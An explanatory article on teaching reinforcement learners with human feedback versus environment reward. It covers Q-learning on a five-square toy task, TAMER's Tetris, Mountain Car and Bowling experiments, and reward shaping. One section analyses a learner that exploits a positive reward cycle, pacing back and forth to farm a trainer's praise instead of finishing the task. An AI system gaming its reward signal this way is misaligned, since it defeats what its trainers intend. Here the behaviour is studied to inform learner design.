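# Teaching a learner by human feedback or by environment reward: sample efficiency and what the trainer must know

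## Reward, human feedback and what a trainer can know

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *learner*, improves at a task by acting, observing what follows and receiving a score. In most work the score comes from a rule that a designer wrote before training began, such as one point for a won game or a small penalty for every second in a maze. It can also come from a person, the *trainer*, who watches the learner and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. People have taught robot dogs, a character in a simulated kitchen and Tetris programs this way.

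Researchers turned to human feedback because learning by trial and error takes many attempts. In *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) estimate that learners starting from scratch need hundreds to hundreds of thousands of trials, and a robotic car cannot attempt a mountain road a thousand times. Human feedback can reduce the number to a handful, even when the trainer knows nothing about the learning algorithm.

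### The learning loop on five squares

In a simple example, five squares lie in a row, with a door after the fifth. The learner starts on the first square and at each step moves left or right. A left move on the first square leaves it there. The reward is 1 when the learner goes through the door and 0 at every other step.

The square the learner stands on is its *state*, and left and right are its *actions*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The best policy here is to always go right, which takes five steps. One run from the first square to the door is an *episode*, after which the learner starts again.

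The learner tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward at the door is worth 1 to a learner about to step through it and $0.9^4$, about 0.66, to one about to leave the first square and walk straight there. Discounting also favours short routes, though sometimes only slightly. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives the example of a rate of 0.99, at which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at 15 steps' distance and 0.84 at 17. At a rate of 0 the learner is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward. A myopic learner does not learn to walk to the door on the five squares, because on the first four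 both moves give an immediate reward of 0 and it has no reason to prefer either.

Many algorithms store a *Q-value* for each pair of state and action, which is the return the learner expects from taking that action in that state. The best-known of them, Q-learning, corrects one Q-value after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learner was in state $s$, took action $a$, received reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$. The reward plus the discounted value of the best action in $s'$ gives a new estimate of the value of taking $a$ in $s$. The term in brackets is the new estimate minus the old one, and the step size $\eta$ sets what fraction of that difference the learner adds to the old estimate.

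Suppose all Q-values start at 0, the step size is 1 and the discount rate is 0.9. In the first episode, every update leaves the value at 0 until the learner goes through the door, when the value of "right on square five" becomes 1. In the second episode, the move from square four to square five earns no reward, but it leads to a square with a value of 1, so "right on square four" becomes 0.9. If the learner walks straight to the door each time, square three gets 0.81 in the third episode, square two 0.73 in the fourth and square one 0.66 in the fifth. The first move therefore gets no credit until episode five, although the learner earned its first reward in episode one. *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example on a three-square grid, where value spreads backwards in the same way.

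Assuming that the learner walks straight to the door was generous. Every Q-value is 0 until the first reward arrives, so the learner has no basis for choosing a move and must *explore*. A learner that chose left or right by tossing a coin would need 30 moves on average to reach the door for the first time. After that, a common compromise is to take the highest-valued action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Q-learning provably converges to the right values in a small world like this one if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, but this guarantee doesn't limit how long it takes.

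The slow backward creep is one form of *credit assignment*, working out which earlier actions deserve the praise or blame for a result. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the feedback in most decision problems as noisy, delayed and containing almost no information about causes. Some algorithms improve on one-step Q-learning by keeping a running record of recent state-action pairs and updating all of them when a reward comes in, so that every square on the route gets some credit after one episode. But they also credit the pointless left moves along the way, and need more episodes to sort the useful steps from the wasted ones.

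### Who judges, when, and what

The reward at the door is an *environment reward*, a number that a fixed rule computes from what happens in the task, with no person judging at the time. If a designer wrote the rule in advance, the rule is a *hand-written reward function*. *Evaluative feedback* is a person's judgement, after seeing a piece of behaviour, of whether it was good or bad.

| | Environment reward | Evaluative feedback |
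|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The designer, once, by writing the rule | The trainer, again and again |
| When | Before training starts | Just after the behaviour |
| What | An event in the task, such as passing the door | A recent action, in the light of where it leads |

The environment reward is 0 whether the learner moves left or right on square three. A trainer watching the screen would press "bad" for left and "good" for right, long before the learner came near the door.

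The main hybrid of human feedback and environment reward is the reward model, a reward function that engineers fit to human judgements and then use to train the learner, so people don't have to be present for all of the training.

Evaluative feedback gives a learner less information than instruction does, because it scores what the learner did without including what it should have done instead. Barto (1995) makes this point in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, where the term covers any score of behaviour, whether or not a person gives it, so the point applies to both human feedback and environment reward. With only two moves this hardly matters, since "bad" for left amounts to "go right". In Tetris, where a falling piece may have dozens of possible resting places, "bad" rules out only one of them.

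Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed the environment reward from the learner's input to give the trainer full control over the learned behaviour. Knox and colleagues argue that adding the two signals together destroys information, because a judgement of a recent action and a reward for an event mean different things. Adding them also requires someone to decide how many points of task reward a "good" is worth.

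### Knowing the task and knowing the learner

On the five squares, knowing the task means knowing that the door is on the right. Trainers can know a task to different degrees, and fairly little knowledge can be enough. Someone who can't fly a helicopter can still see that it is about to crash. A trainer may also see that a game has gone badly without being able to name the mistake. Knox and Stone point out that advice is then much harder to give than a plain "bad".

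Knowledge of the learner is a separate matter, and covers its algorithm, its features and its current estimates. A trainer might know, for instance, that the learner runs Q-learning with a discount rate of 0.9. The *features* are the aspects of the situation that the learner can register. If the learner on the five squares could register only whether there was a wall immediately to its left, squares two to five would be identical to it, and one "good" for going right on square two would also change its behaviour on the other three. A trainer who could read the learner's current estimates in its table of Q-values would know which squares were still unsettled and could save feedback for those.

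Knox and Stone separated the two kinds of knowledge in their experiments. Nine people trained learners to play Tetris, and nineteen trained learners on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. The experimenters told the trainers how performance would be measured and showed them the state and the action on a screen, but told them nothing about the features or the algorithm. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program. They did have some experience of the learner's behaviour. In Tetris, each trainer had two practice runs before the one that counted, enough time to notice how quickly a learner responds to a key press. In what follows, "ignorant" means ignorant of the features and the algorithm.

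### What "fewer trials" counts

*Sample complexity* is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given standard. A figure for it means little unless the unit is stated, and at least five units are in use.

| Unit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Environment steps | Single actions in the task |
| Episodes | Complete runs, such as games |
| Labels | Separate human judgements |
| Trainer minutes | The time a person spends watching, including the silences |
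| Design hours | Expert time spent on the reward function, the features and the tuning |

Which unit of sample efficiency matters depends on what is scarce. Computing gets cheaper every year, as Knox and colleagues observe, but experience in the physical world does not. A robot that acts ten times a second needs 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to collect ten thousand samples, however fast its processor. In a simulator, the same ten thousand steps may take almost no time or money. The Atari-100k benchmark measures how well a learner plays after 100,000 environment steps. Learners can do better on it by storing old steps and learning from each one many times, which reduces the steps they need but takes more computation. The benchmark includes only 26 games, all of which existing methods could already solve, and leaves out games that need a great deal of exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

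Even steps and episodes can give different measures of experience. In the Tetris experiment, learners running TAMER, a program that learns from human approval alone, cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. On the usual board, ten cells wide, that takes about 165 pieces, while a game in which the learner clears no lines ends within 50 pieces. Three games of good play can therefore contain more experience than several games of bad play, a difference that is lost when experience is counted in games.

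The larger reversals appear when the standard or the unit changes. One of the rival methods in Knox and Stone's comparison, a genetic algorithm, learned nothing in its first 500 games but was clearing 586,103 lines per game by game 3,000. Human feedback reaches a standard of 60 lines hundreds of games sooner, but it never reaches 1,000, since the best single game by any trainer's learner cleared 809. The genetic algorithm wins on trainer time because it uses none. Knox and Stone don't report trainer minutes, but they do report fewer than one piece per second, so a game of 165 pieces took its trainer more than 165 seconds. Design time is even harder to see, because a count of games leaves out work such as hand-coding the weights that another rival, a form of policy iteration, started from, which already cleared about 30 lines per game.

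In the five-square example, a trainer can give feedback on the learner's first move, which saves steps, but has to be there to watch. A reward of 1 for reaching the door takes one line of code and can run all night unattended.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that an ignorant trainer can teach efficiently, as measured in steps and episodes, has four premises. The two 2009 papers contain most of this argument, though neither presents it as a proof.

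1. The trainer can tell better actions from worse ones.
2. That judgement already counts long-run consequences, so praise and blame fall on recent actions.
3. The learner reads the feedback as the trainer means it.
4. The trainer watches and corrects, and so need not predict the learner.

If all four hold, a trainer who knows nothing of the algorithm can teach efficiently.

The trainer needs only fairly coarse judgement. If a person's feedback ranks the actions in each state in the same order as the true Q-values, a learner that always picks the action with the highest expected feedback will follow the best policy, whatever the sizes of the numbers. On the five squares, the trainer has to make only five judgements, each that right is better than left. Knox and Stone note that a trainer may be unable to judge when the learner's behaviour is hidden for a time or when its results show only much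 later.

Most of the saving comes from the trainer's foresight. Knox and colleagues give the example of checkers, where a program might receive a reward of 0 until the game ends, while a human trainer can immediately mark down a move that will lead to trouble, even if it loses no pieces now. Barto had described a mechanical counterpart, the adaptive critic, which learns to predict future reward and turns its predictions into an immediate score for each action. A learner that attends only to this score therefore ends up serving the long-run goal. The adaptive critic has to learn its predictions from experience, the slow process that took five episodes on the five squares, whereas a human trainer already has them. With such a trainer, even the myopic learner with a discount rate of 0 can learn to go right from the first square. The remaining credit assignment problem is to work out which action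 in the last few seconds the trainer had in mind.

How far people judge this way is an empirical question. Knox and colleagues conjecture that they do and cite the Tetris results as support, but say they have not tested it. The results fit the conjecture but do not establish it, since a trainer could also do well in Tetris by judging how tidy the board looks after each piece. A trainer's foresight can also be wrong, and a trainer with a mistaken theory of checkers will quickly teach that theory to the learner.

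The third premise is about the learner, which someone must design to take "good" to mean "that was the right thing to do there". A learner that treated each "good" as a reward to accumulate could learn to pace back and forth between two squares. The trainer doesn't need to know which kind of learner they are teaching, but only because a designer has already chosen the right kind. To do that, the designer needed to know something about how people give feedback. This moves part of the burden from the trainer to the designer, which is worthwhile when one designer serves many trainers.

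A trainer can watch a learner and correct it during a run, whereas someone who writes a reward function must foresee what the learner will do in pursuit of the reward and cannot revise the function until the run is over. The trainer can keep marking down an unwanted action until its expected feedback falls below that of some alternative, which the learner then tries. Knox and Stone found that this provided enough exploration in both their tasks without any random moves. They add that it would fail if the trainer had never thought of the best action or could not value it. It also requires someone to be paying attention when the mistake appears.

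Such a trainer can teach efficiently, though a better-informed teacher might be faster still. In teaching theory, the teaching dimension is the fewest steps or examples the best possible teacher needs in the hardest case.

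## How a trainer's judgements cut down trial and error

A trainer who can tell better moves from worse ones, taking their later consequences into account, spares a learner the jobs of finding the reward and carrying its value back, move by move, to the decisions that led to it. The five-square task is small enough that we can count how much trial and error each job takes.

### Counting moves on the five squares

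A coin-tossing learner takes 30 moves on average to reach the door for the first time. It needs an average of two moves to get from square one to square two. Getting from square two to square three takes four, because half the time the learner steps back first and has to repeat the earlier stretch. Each later square takes two more moves than the one before, so the total is 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 = 30.

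One-step Q-learning then needs four more rewarded episodes before the first square has a value. With a step size of 1 and ties broken by coin toss, those episodes take 21, 14, 9 and 6 moves on average, because the learner wanders only on squares that don't have a value yet. Including the first episode, the learner makes 80 moves on average, and from the sixth episode on it walks straight to the door.

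A trainer can replace the reward by pressing "bad" after every left move. The learner keeps an expected score for each move on each square and always takes the higher-scoring one, so it drops any move that has earned a "bad". At worst, it tries left once on each of the five squares, and the trainer corrects it five times. The error on square one adds one move, because the wall keeps the learner in place. Each of the other four adds two, the step back and the return. With the five moves of the straight walk, that makes at most 14 moves, all in the first episode.

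The coin toss makes the random learner's task easier, because a right move is as likely as a left one. If the learner has three buttons and two of them lead left, the average time to the first reward rises from 30 moves to 171. With ten squares instead of five, it rises to 6,108. The corrected learner needs at most 23 moves with five squares and 48 with ten.

Whitehead (1991) proved a general version of this for Q-learning. In tasks with predictable moves, a reward only at the goal and starting values of zero, the learner's first search is a random walk. If a random move is more likely to take the learner away from the goal than towards it, the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest distance in the task. Whitehead expected many interesting tasks to be like this. For example, a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random will mostly make useless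 or harmful moves.

His remedy was an "external critic" who scores each move just after it happens. The learner averages these scores separately from the reward and adds the average to the Q-value when choosing a move. The search time then grows no faster than the product of the number of states, the number of actions and the greatest distance to the goal. If the critic scores only one move in ten, the bound is ten times higher but still far from exponential.

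Some moves are still wasted because the score arrives after the learner has left the square. The learner can't use a "bad" until it comes back, so most errors on the five squares waste two moves. Whitehead showed that if the learner can undo a move, or start again after each "bad", the bound depends on the length of the best route rather than the size of the task. His critic is always right, though, and he warns that a poor one would mislead the learner.

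### A lock with ten choices

A combination lock makes the first search much harder. The learner must make ten two-way choices correctly in a row to get a reward, and any error sends it back to the start. A learner that guesses needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 2,046 moves, to succeed once. One-step Q-learning then needs another 1,022 attempts to carry the value back through the nine earlier choices.

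Suppose a lock opens only after 10 correct two-way choices in a row. If a trainer marks each wrong choice as the learner makes it, the learner needs at most 10 corrections and opens the lock within 11 attempts and 65 moves. Each choice added to the lock requires at most one more correction, but it doubles the average number of attempts a learner needs when guessing at random without a trainer. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses such a lock as the classical example of how badly random exploration can fail in sequential decision making.

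### What a learner can do without a trainer

Random guessing is a weak baseline, and better algorithms close much of the gap. One improvement is to update many steps at once. If the learner on the five squares stores its first episode and replays the updates from last to first, every square on the route immediately gets its correct value, and the total falls from 80 moves to 30. With the same method, the learner on the lock can credit all ten choices after one success. It still needs the first 1,024 attempts, because it has no reward to spread back until it succeeds.

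The learner has to explore less blindly to shorten its first search. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes undirected exploration, which picks actions at random whatever has happened before, from directed exploration, which uses what the learner has recorded, such as how often it has tried each action. Directed exploration can be very simple. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons (1993) studied Q-learning with a reward of -1 for every step and starting values of 0. Moves the learner has tried then look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps heading for untried moves. In the worst case, the number of steps to the goal grows with the cube of the number of states, and no algorithm that starts without knowledge has a better order of growth across all such tasks. Their companion paper, *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement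 Learning*, corrects earlier work that had found learning from scratch to be often exponential, by showing that a change in the reward or the starting values is enough to avoid this.

On the five squares, a learner of this kind that doesn't discount and goes left whenever two values tie reaches the door in 15 moves, one more than the corrected learner's worst case, though it needs some later episodes to settle its values. On the lock, a learner that remembers which choices sent it back and never repeats them needs at most 65 moves, the same limit as the corrected learner, because a restart marks an error as promptly as a trainer would.

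Human judgement saves the most trial and error when mistakes show up late in a task, and rather little when they show up at once. For example, if a lock requires ten two-way choices and shows an error only after the tenth, there are 1,024 possible sequences. A learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 512 attempts on average to open it. With a trainer who knows the combination and watches every choice, the learner needs at most 10 corrections.

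Good exploration is also harder in large tasks than in small ones. In an example from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), the number of episodes that short-sighted exploration needs doubles with each added step, while for two better families of method it grows only in proportion to the number of steps. One family treats untried actions as promising until experience shows otherwise, and the other acts on a random draw from the values that the learner still considers plausible. The first works well when a program can list all the states, but is hard to scale up. *ReversedQ* (2026) tests a new variant of Q-learning on a lock with two corridors, one ending in a reward of 0.25 and the other in a reward of 1, so a learner can easily settle for the smaller reward. The new variant needed fewer episodes than an older randomised one.

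Most tasks are easier to learn by trial and error than a lock. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) notes that practical systems often succeed by exploring at random, although worst-case theory predicts that this takes exponentially many trials. The counts above are therefore an upper range for what a trainer can save, and the saving in an ordinary task has to be measured by experiment.

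### How TAMER learns from a key press

Knox and Stone (2008) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a learner that tries to predict what the trainer would think of each possible action.

The prediction comes from a simple model. A designer chooses a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ that describe an action in its situation, and the model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

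$$\hat H(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

At each step the learner computes $\hat H$ for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. If the trainer then gives feedback $h$, positive or negative, the learner compares it with the prediction and corrects the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,\big[\,h - \hat H(s,a)\,\big]\,\phi(s,a)$$

Suppose the learner on the five squares has one weight for each pair of square and move, all starting at 0, with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. It goes left on square three and the trainer gives it a score of -1. The weight for that move falls to -0.1 while the weight for going right stays at 0, so the learner goes right the next time it reaches square three. The weight of -0.1 is still far from the trainer's score of -1, but it is enough to rank going right above going left.

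This update resembles the Q-learning rule without its estimate of future reward. Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, into a TAMER learner. The main changes are to set the discount rate to 0, replace the reward with the trainer's feedback, always choose the action with the highest predicted feedback, and skip the update when there is no feedback. They advise starting from a Sarsa learner that already works in the task, which means someone must already have chosen good features.

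With a discount rate of 0, the trainer does the planning ahead, and the learner has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect praise.

If the trainer gives no feedback, a TAMER learner leaves its weights unchanged instead of treating the silence as a score of 0, since the trainer may have looked away or may have left, satisfied with its behavior. The learner can then keep acting on its model without supervision. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the learner improved, so the model gives new feedback enough weight to adapt to those changes.

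In Tetris a piece takes more than a second to fall, and the trainer has time to judge the previous placement. Mountain Car is faster, with an action about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time a person has reacted, the learner has taken several more. For such tasks Knox and Stone spread each key press over the recent past. They assume a probability density $f$ for the delay between an action and the key press that it provokes. An action that lasted from $t_i$ to $t_{i-1}$ seconds before the key press then receives credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant it:

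$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} f(x)\,dx$$

For Mountain Car, the trainer's delay was modelled as uniformly distributed between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, on the grounds that nobody reacts in less than 0.2. An action that has just ended when the trainer presses the key therefore gets no credit. The one before it, which lasted from 0.30 to 0.15 seconds before the key press, gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The learner averages the features of these actions using those weights and applies its usual update to the result. Some of the credit will go to the wrong action, but only to one taken within a fraction of a second of the key press.

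### Tetris

Of the nine Tetris trainers, five had a background in artificial intelligence and four had none in computer science. Trainers were told to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen for the recorded session of ten games, though they could practise for longer. The trainer whose learner played best would win a bottle of vodka or a dinner. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of game five because they did not think they could improve the learner further.

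Knox and Stone compared the learners' scores with published results for four methods that learn without a trainer:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning (RRL-KBR) | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
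| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The table overstates TAMER's early advantage in several ways. The three strongest methods play a hundred games or more before they change anything, so at game three they have not started to learn, and their designers were aiming for a high final score. The zero for policy iteration is also odd, because its hand-set starting weights already clear about 30 lines. Knox and Stone write that the same method reached several thousand lines after roughly 50 games, but the table gives 1,500. A version of the relational learner that its own developers rejected had cleared about 42 lines by its third game, compared with TAMER's 66, though it later unlearned everything and ended up worse than random play.

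TAMER's designers also supplied a lot of knowledge. The learner picked each piece's landing spot from a list instead of steering the piece down, and it could compute the board that each placement would produce. It described the board with 22 features from earlier research, including the height of each column, the differences between neighbouring columns and the number of covered holes. Good players look at similar things, so a single "bad" for a placement that left a hole could lower the score of every later placement that did the same. But policy iteration used the same features and still needed many more games, so the features can't account for TAMER's whole lead.

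Knox and Stone suspected that the learner, rather than the trainers' judgement, kept scores at 66 lines, because other programs with the same features and the same kind of linear model had cleared hundreds of thousands. They suggested two explanations. The correction after each piece was small and constant, or the features were rich enough to describe a good way of playing but too limited to predict a person's approval. Their 2010 paper, *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, reported an improved version whose final scores were "anecdotally five to ten times as high". That would be between 330 and 660 lines, which supports their suspicion that much of the earlier limit came from the algorithm. The best program in the table still scored hundreds of times higher, and later work added environment reward to close this kind of gap.

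### Mountain Car

Mountain Car requires more foresight from the trainer. The car has to reverse up the hill on the left before it can reach the flag at the top of the hill on the right, so a trainer who praised every move towards the flag would teach it to get stuck.

Nineteen people each trained three learners for twenty episodes, and Knox and Stone counted only each person's second and third learners. This time they ran the comparison algorithm, Sarsa, themselves, with the same features as the TAMER learner. They tuned one version to do as well as possible over the first 3 episodes and another over the first 20. Each step subtracted one point, so the score measured how quickly the car reached the flag.

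On average, the human-trained learners beat the Sarsa version tuned for 3 episodes throughout. They beat the version tuned for 20 episodes for the first five episodes, then did about as well. Over the whole run, they used fewer steps than either version. Learners taught by the best five trainers consistently beat both versions, while those taught by the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 episodes.

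This lead is much smaller than the one in Tetris, but probably more reliable, because Knox and Stone searched through fifty or more rounds of settings to find the best for Sarsa. The 3 or 20 episodes don't include those trial runs, which a designer working with a real robot would also have had to carry out.

Four of the Mountain Car trainers had no computer science background, and they did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. (Knox and Stone say a quarter of the trainers could not program, but four of nineteen is closer to a fifth.) The trainers did get some non-mathematical information about the learner, though, in advice on how to teach it. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to hold back praise until the learner did what they wanted and then to praise it heavily. They told the Mountain Car trainers that the learner does best with consistent feedback given very shortly after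 the action, and that more frequent feedback helps up to a point.

The same instructions, written for participants from artificial intelligence, told them to drive the car themselves before teaching, until they had a clear idea of the fastest way to the flag. Their foresight about backing up the hill therefore came partly from their own recent trial and error. This doesn't weaken the case for human feedback much, since a person can learn to rock a car up a hill in a few attempts and then teach any number of learners. But the experiment shows only what trainers who know the task can do, not how well they would have judged without the practice.

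### Bowling from the screen

The early TAMER learners relied on short lists of hand-picked features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the list with a neural network that takes the screen image as input. They tested it on the Atari game *Bowling*, in which the player moves a figure up or down, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins.

Two screen images of 160 by 160 pixels contain 51,200 numbers, far too many for a network to learn to interpret in fifteen minutes. The researchers therefore trained the first part of the network in advance, without human feedback, on screens from random play. It learned to compress each pair of images into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild them. Only the small last part, which turns those 100 numbers into a predicted score for each action, learned from the trainer. The program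 also stored every piece of feedback, about 1,000 in a session, and trained on each one many times.

Nine people each played two games of *Bowling*, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained a new learner for fifteen minutes. All nine learners did at least as well as their trainers, and six did better. On average, the learners passed their trainers after seven minutes of training, and after fifteen they passed the professional game tester whose score researchers used as the human standard. The comparison with the trainers is rough, because two games don't measure a person's skill well, but it fits the idea that judging how well a game is played is easier than playing it well.

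The original TAMER, with its linear model, learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time, which shows how much the earlier results depended on good features. Two programs that learned from the game's own score also failed to learn in fifteen minutes. According to Warnell and colleagues, programs of that kind scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270 even after days of training over 50 to 100 million steps. At about 20 frames a second, a fifteen-minute session is roughly 18,000 steps, several thousand times fewer, not counting the random play used to train the first part of the network.

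The lead in final score did not last. In 2020 Agent57, a DeepMind program that learned from game scores, beat the human standard on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including *Bowling*, after training on billions of frames. The experiment's lasting result is therefore the speed of learning, shown on one game that suits human feedback especially well because a few key presses decide each throw and the score comes only after the ball has hit the pins.

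*Bowling* also shows that trainers do not always rely on foresight in practice. Warnell and colleagues found that people tended to wait until the pins had fallen before they pressed a key, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The researchers had assumed a delay spread evenly over the last four seconds. The learners did worse with a density from Knox and Stone's work, which puts less than 1 per cent of the credit on anything more than two seconds old. The trainers were judging the result rather than the throw, and the learners could connect the two only because a designer had allowed for the delay.

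## What a learner should take "good" and "bad" to mean

A key press gives the learning algorithm only a number. The algorithm can treat "good" as a reward to accumulate, as a label that marks the action as right, or as a comparison with what the learner usually does in that situation. The difference hardly matters in a task with a single choice, such as which of two levers to press, because "good" makes the learner repeat the action under all three interpretations. It matters once the learner can return to a place where it has already earned praise.

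The third premise of the argument for ignorant trainers was that the learner interprets feedback as the trainer means it. Whether that holds depends on how people use praise and blame, and on how each kind of learner uses them.

### Praise as a reward to accumulate

Suppose a trainer on the five squares gives 1 for each right move and 0 for each left move. The door itself pays nothing now, and the learner maximises its return from the trainer's points. On square five it can leave, which earns 1 and ends the episode. It can also step back to square four for 0, return to square five for 1, and do the same again for ever. With a discount rate of $\gamma$, pacing is worth

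$$0 + \gamma + 0 + \gamma^3 + 0 + \gamma^5 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

This is more than 1 whenever $\gamma + \gamma^2 > 1$, that is, when $\gamma$ is above 0.618. At $\gamma = 0.9$, pacing from square five is worth 4.74. The learner's best plan from the start is to walk to square five and pace there forever, which is worth 6.55, compared with 4.10 for walking straight out. The learner therefore never leaves, even though the trainer praised every correct move and no incorrect one.

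Such a loop is a *positive reward cycle*, in which the learner returns to where it was with a net gain and can do it again. A deadline doesn't remove the problem. If the episode stops after seven moves and the learner doesn't discount future rewards, it can step back once, return and still leave in time, with six points instead of five.

The trainer can stop the pacing by giving -1 for each left move. A learner that steps back from square five, returns and then leaves now gets $-1 + \gamma + \gamma^2$, which is less than the 1 it gets for leaving directly, for any discount rate below 1. A milder penalty can be enough. At a discount rate of 0.9 it has to exceed 0.71, and at 0.5 the trainer needs no penalty. The right balance of praise and blame therefore depends on the learner's discount rate, which the trainer may not know.

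A penalty as large as the praise is safe on the five squares because every loop there contains at least as many punished left moves as praised right ones. On other maps a loop can contain more praised steps than punished ones, so the learner can still gain by repeating it even with equal weights.

### Bonuses that cannot pay for a loop

Designers who write reward functions meet the same trap when they try *reward shaping*, adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays a bonus for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

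$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding such bonuses to any environment reward doesn't change which policy is best. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, can make a worse policy look best in some task, so a designer needs to know more about the task to use one safely. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses of other forms.

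The reason is a cancellation. Over an episode of $T$ moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each potential in between enters once with a plus and once with a minus. If the potential of the exit is 0, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. If the learner never leaves and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to nothing and the total is again $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every route from the same starting point earns the same total bonus, so the bonuses can't make one route better than another.

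On the five squares, suppose the potential is minus the distance to the door, from -5 on square one to -1 on square five, and the discount rate is 0.9. Moving right then gives a reward of 1.4 on the first square, 1.3 on the second, and so on down to 1.0 for leaving. Stepping back from square five gives -0.8 and returning gives 1.1, so each loop has a discounted gain of 0.19. Repeated for ever, the loops add up to exactly 1, the same as leaving at once. From square one, the total discounted reward is 5 for every route, even if the learner pushes against the wall for ever and gets 0.5 each time. If the door also gives a reward of 1, the learner leaves, because only that reward differs between routes.

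These bonuses can't replace a trainer, though they look much like a trainer's key presses, positive for right and mostly negative for left. Without the reward at the door, every policy earns the same and the learner has nothing to learn. A trainer who is the only source of reward has to make some behaviour worth more than the rest, and by the theorem, potential-based bonuses can't do that. The scheme of 1 for right and -1 for left, which isn't potential-based for any discount rate below 1, does this and teaches the learner to leave.

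Potential-based bonuses give the learner a head start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving them makes the same updates throughout as one that gets no bonuses but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The designer still needs to know the learner's discount rate, which appears in the formula for the bonuses.

### Praise as a label

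A learner can avoid loops altogether if it doesn't try to collect praise. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Social is special* that evaluative feedback works best as information about the value of an action. In their example, a mentor praises Allen for short, clear sentences, and Allen keeps writing that way after the mentor stops reading his work. Someone who wrote that way only for praise would stop once the praise ended. A reward-maximising program that keeps updating after its trainer leaves would also lose the trained behaviour, because it records each silence as a reward of 0.

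In Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, the question becomes which kind of learner people's feedback suits. The paper sets out two models of a learner that receives feedback $f$ between -1 and 1. The reward-maximising model is the one that paces. Its Q-values add up the trainer's feedback instead of environment reward:

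$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\big]$$

and the learner takes the action with the highest value. The "action-signalling" model assumes instead that the trainer has a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind and that each piece of feedback is evidence about it. After a history $h$ of actions and feedback, the learner works out how probable each candidate policy is by Bayes' rule:

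$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*)\,\prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

Here $P(\pi^*)$ is how probable the learner took the policy to be before any feedback. The other factor states how likely the trainer was to give that feedback if $\pi^*$ was the target:

$$P(f \mid s,a,\pi^*) = \begin{cases} 1/(1+e^{-\beta f}) & \text{if } \pi^*(s)=a \\ 1/(1+e^{\beta f}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $\beta$, which Ho and colleagues set to 2, is how reliable the learner takes the feedback to be. In each state the learner adds up the probabilities of all the policies that recommend a given action and takes the action with the largest total:

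$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{\pi^*:\,\pi^*(s)=a} P(\pi^* \mid h)$$

There are 32 possible policies on the five squares. If the learner starts by treating them as equally likely, one full-strength "good" for leaving from square five raises the probability that right is the correct move there from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. Feedback of 0 is equally likely under every policy, so it doesn't change these probabilities. Going back to square four for more praise would only make the learner more certain about square four, so a trainer who gives 1 for right and 0 for left teaches this learner to leave.

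### Which learner people teach

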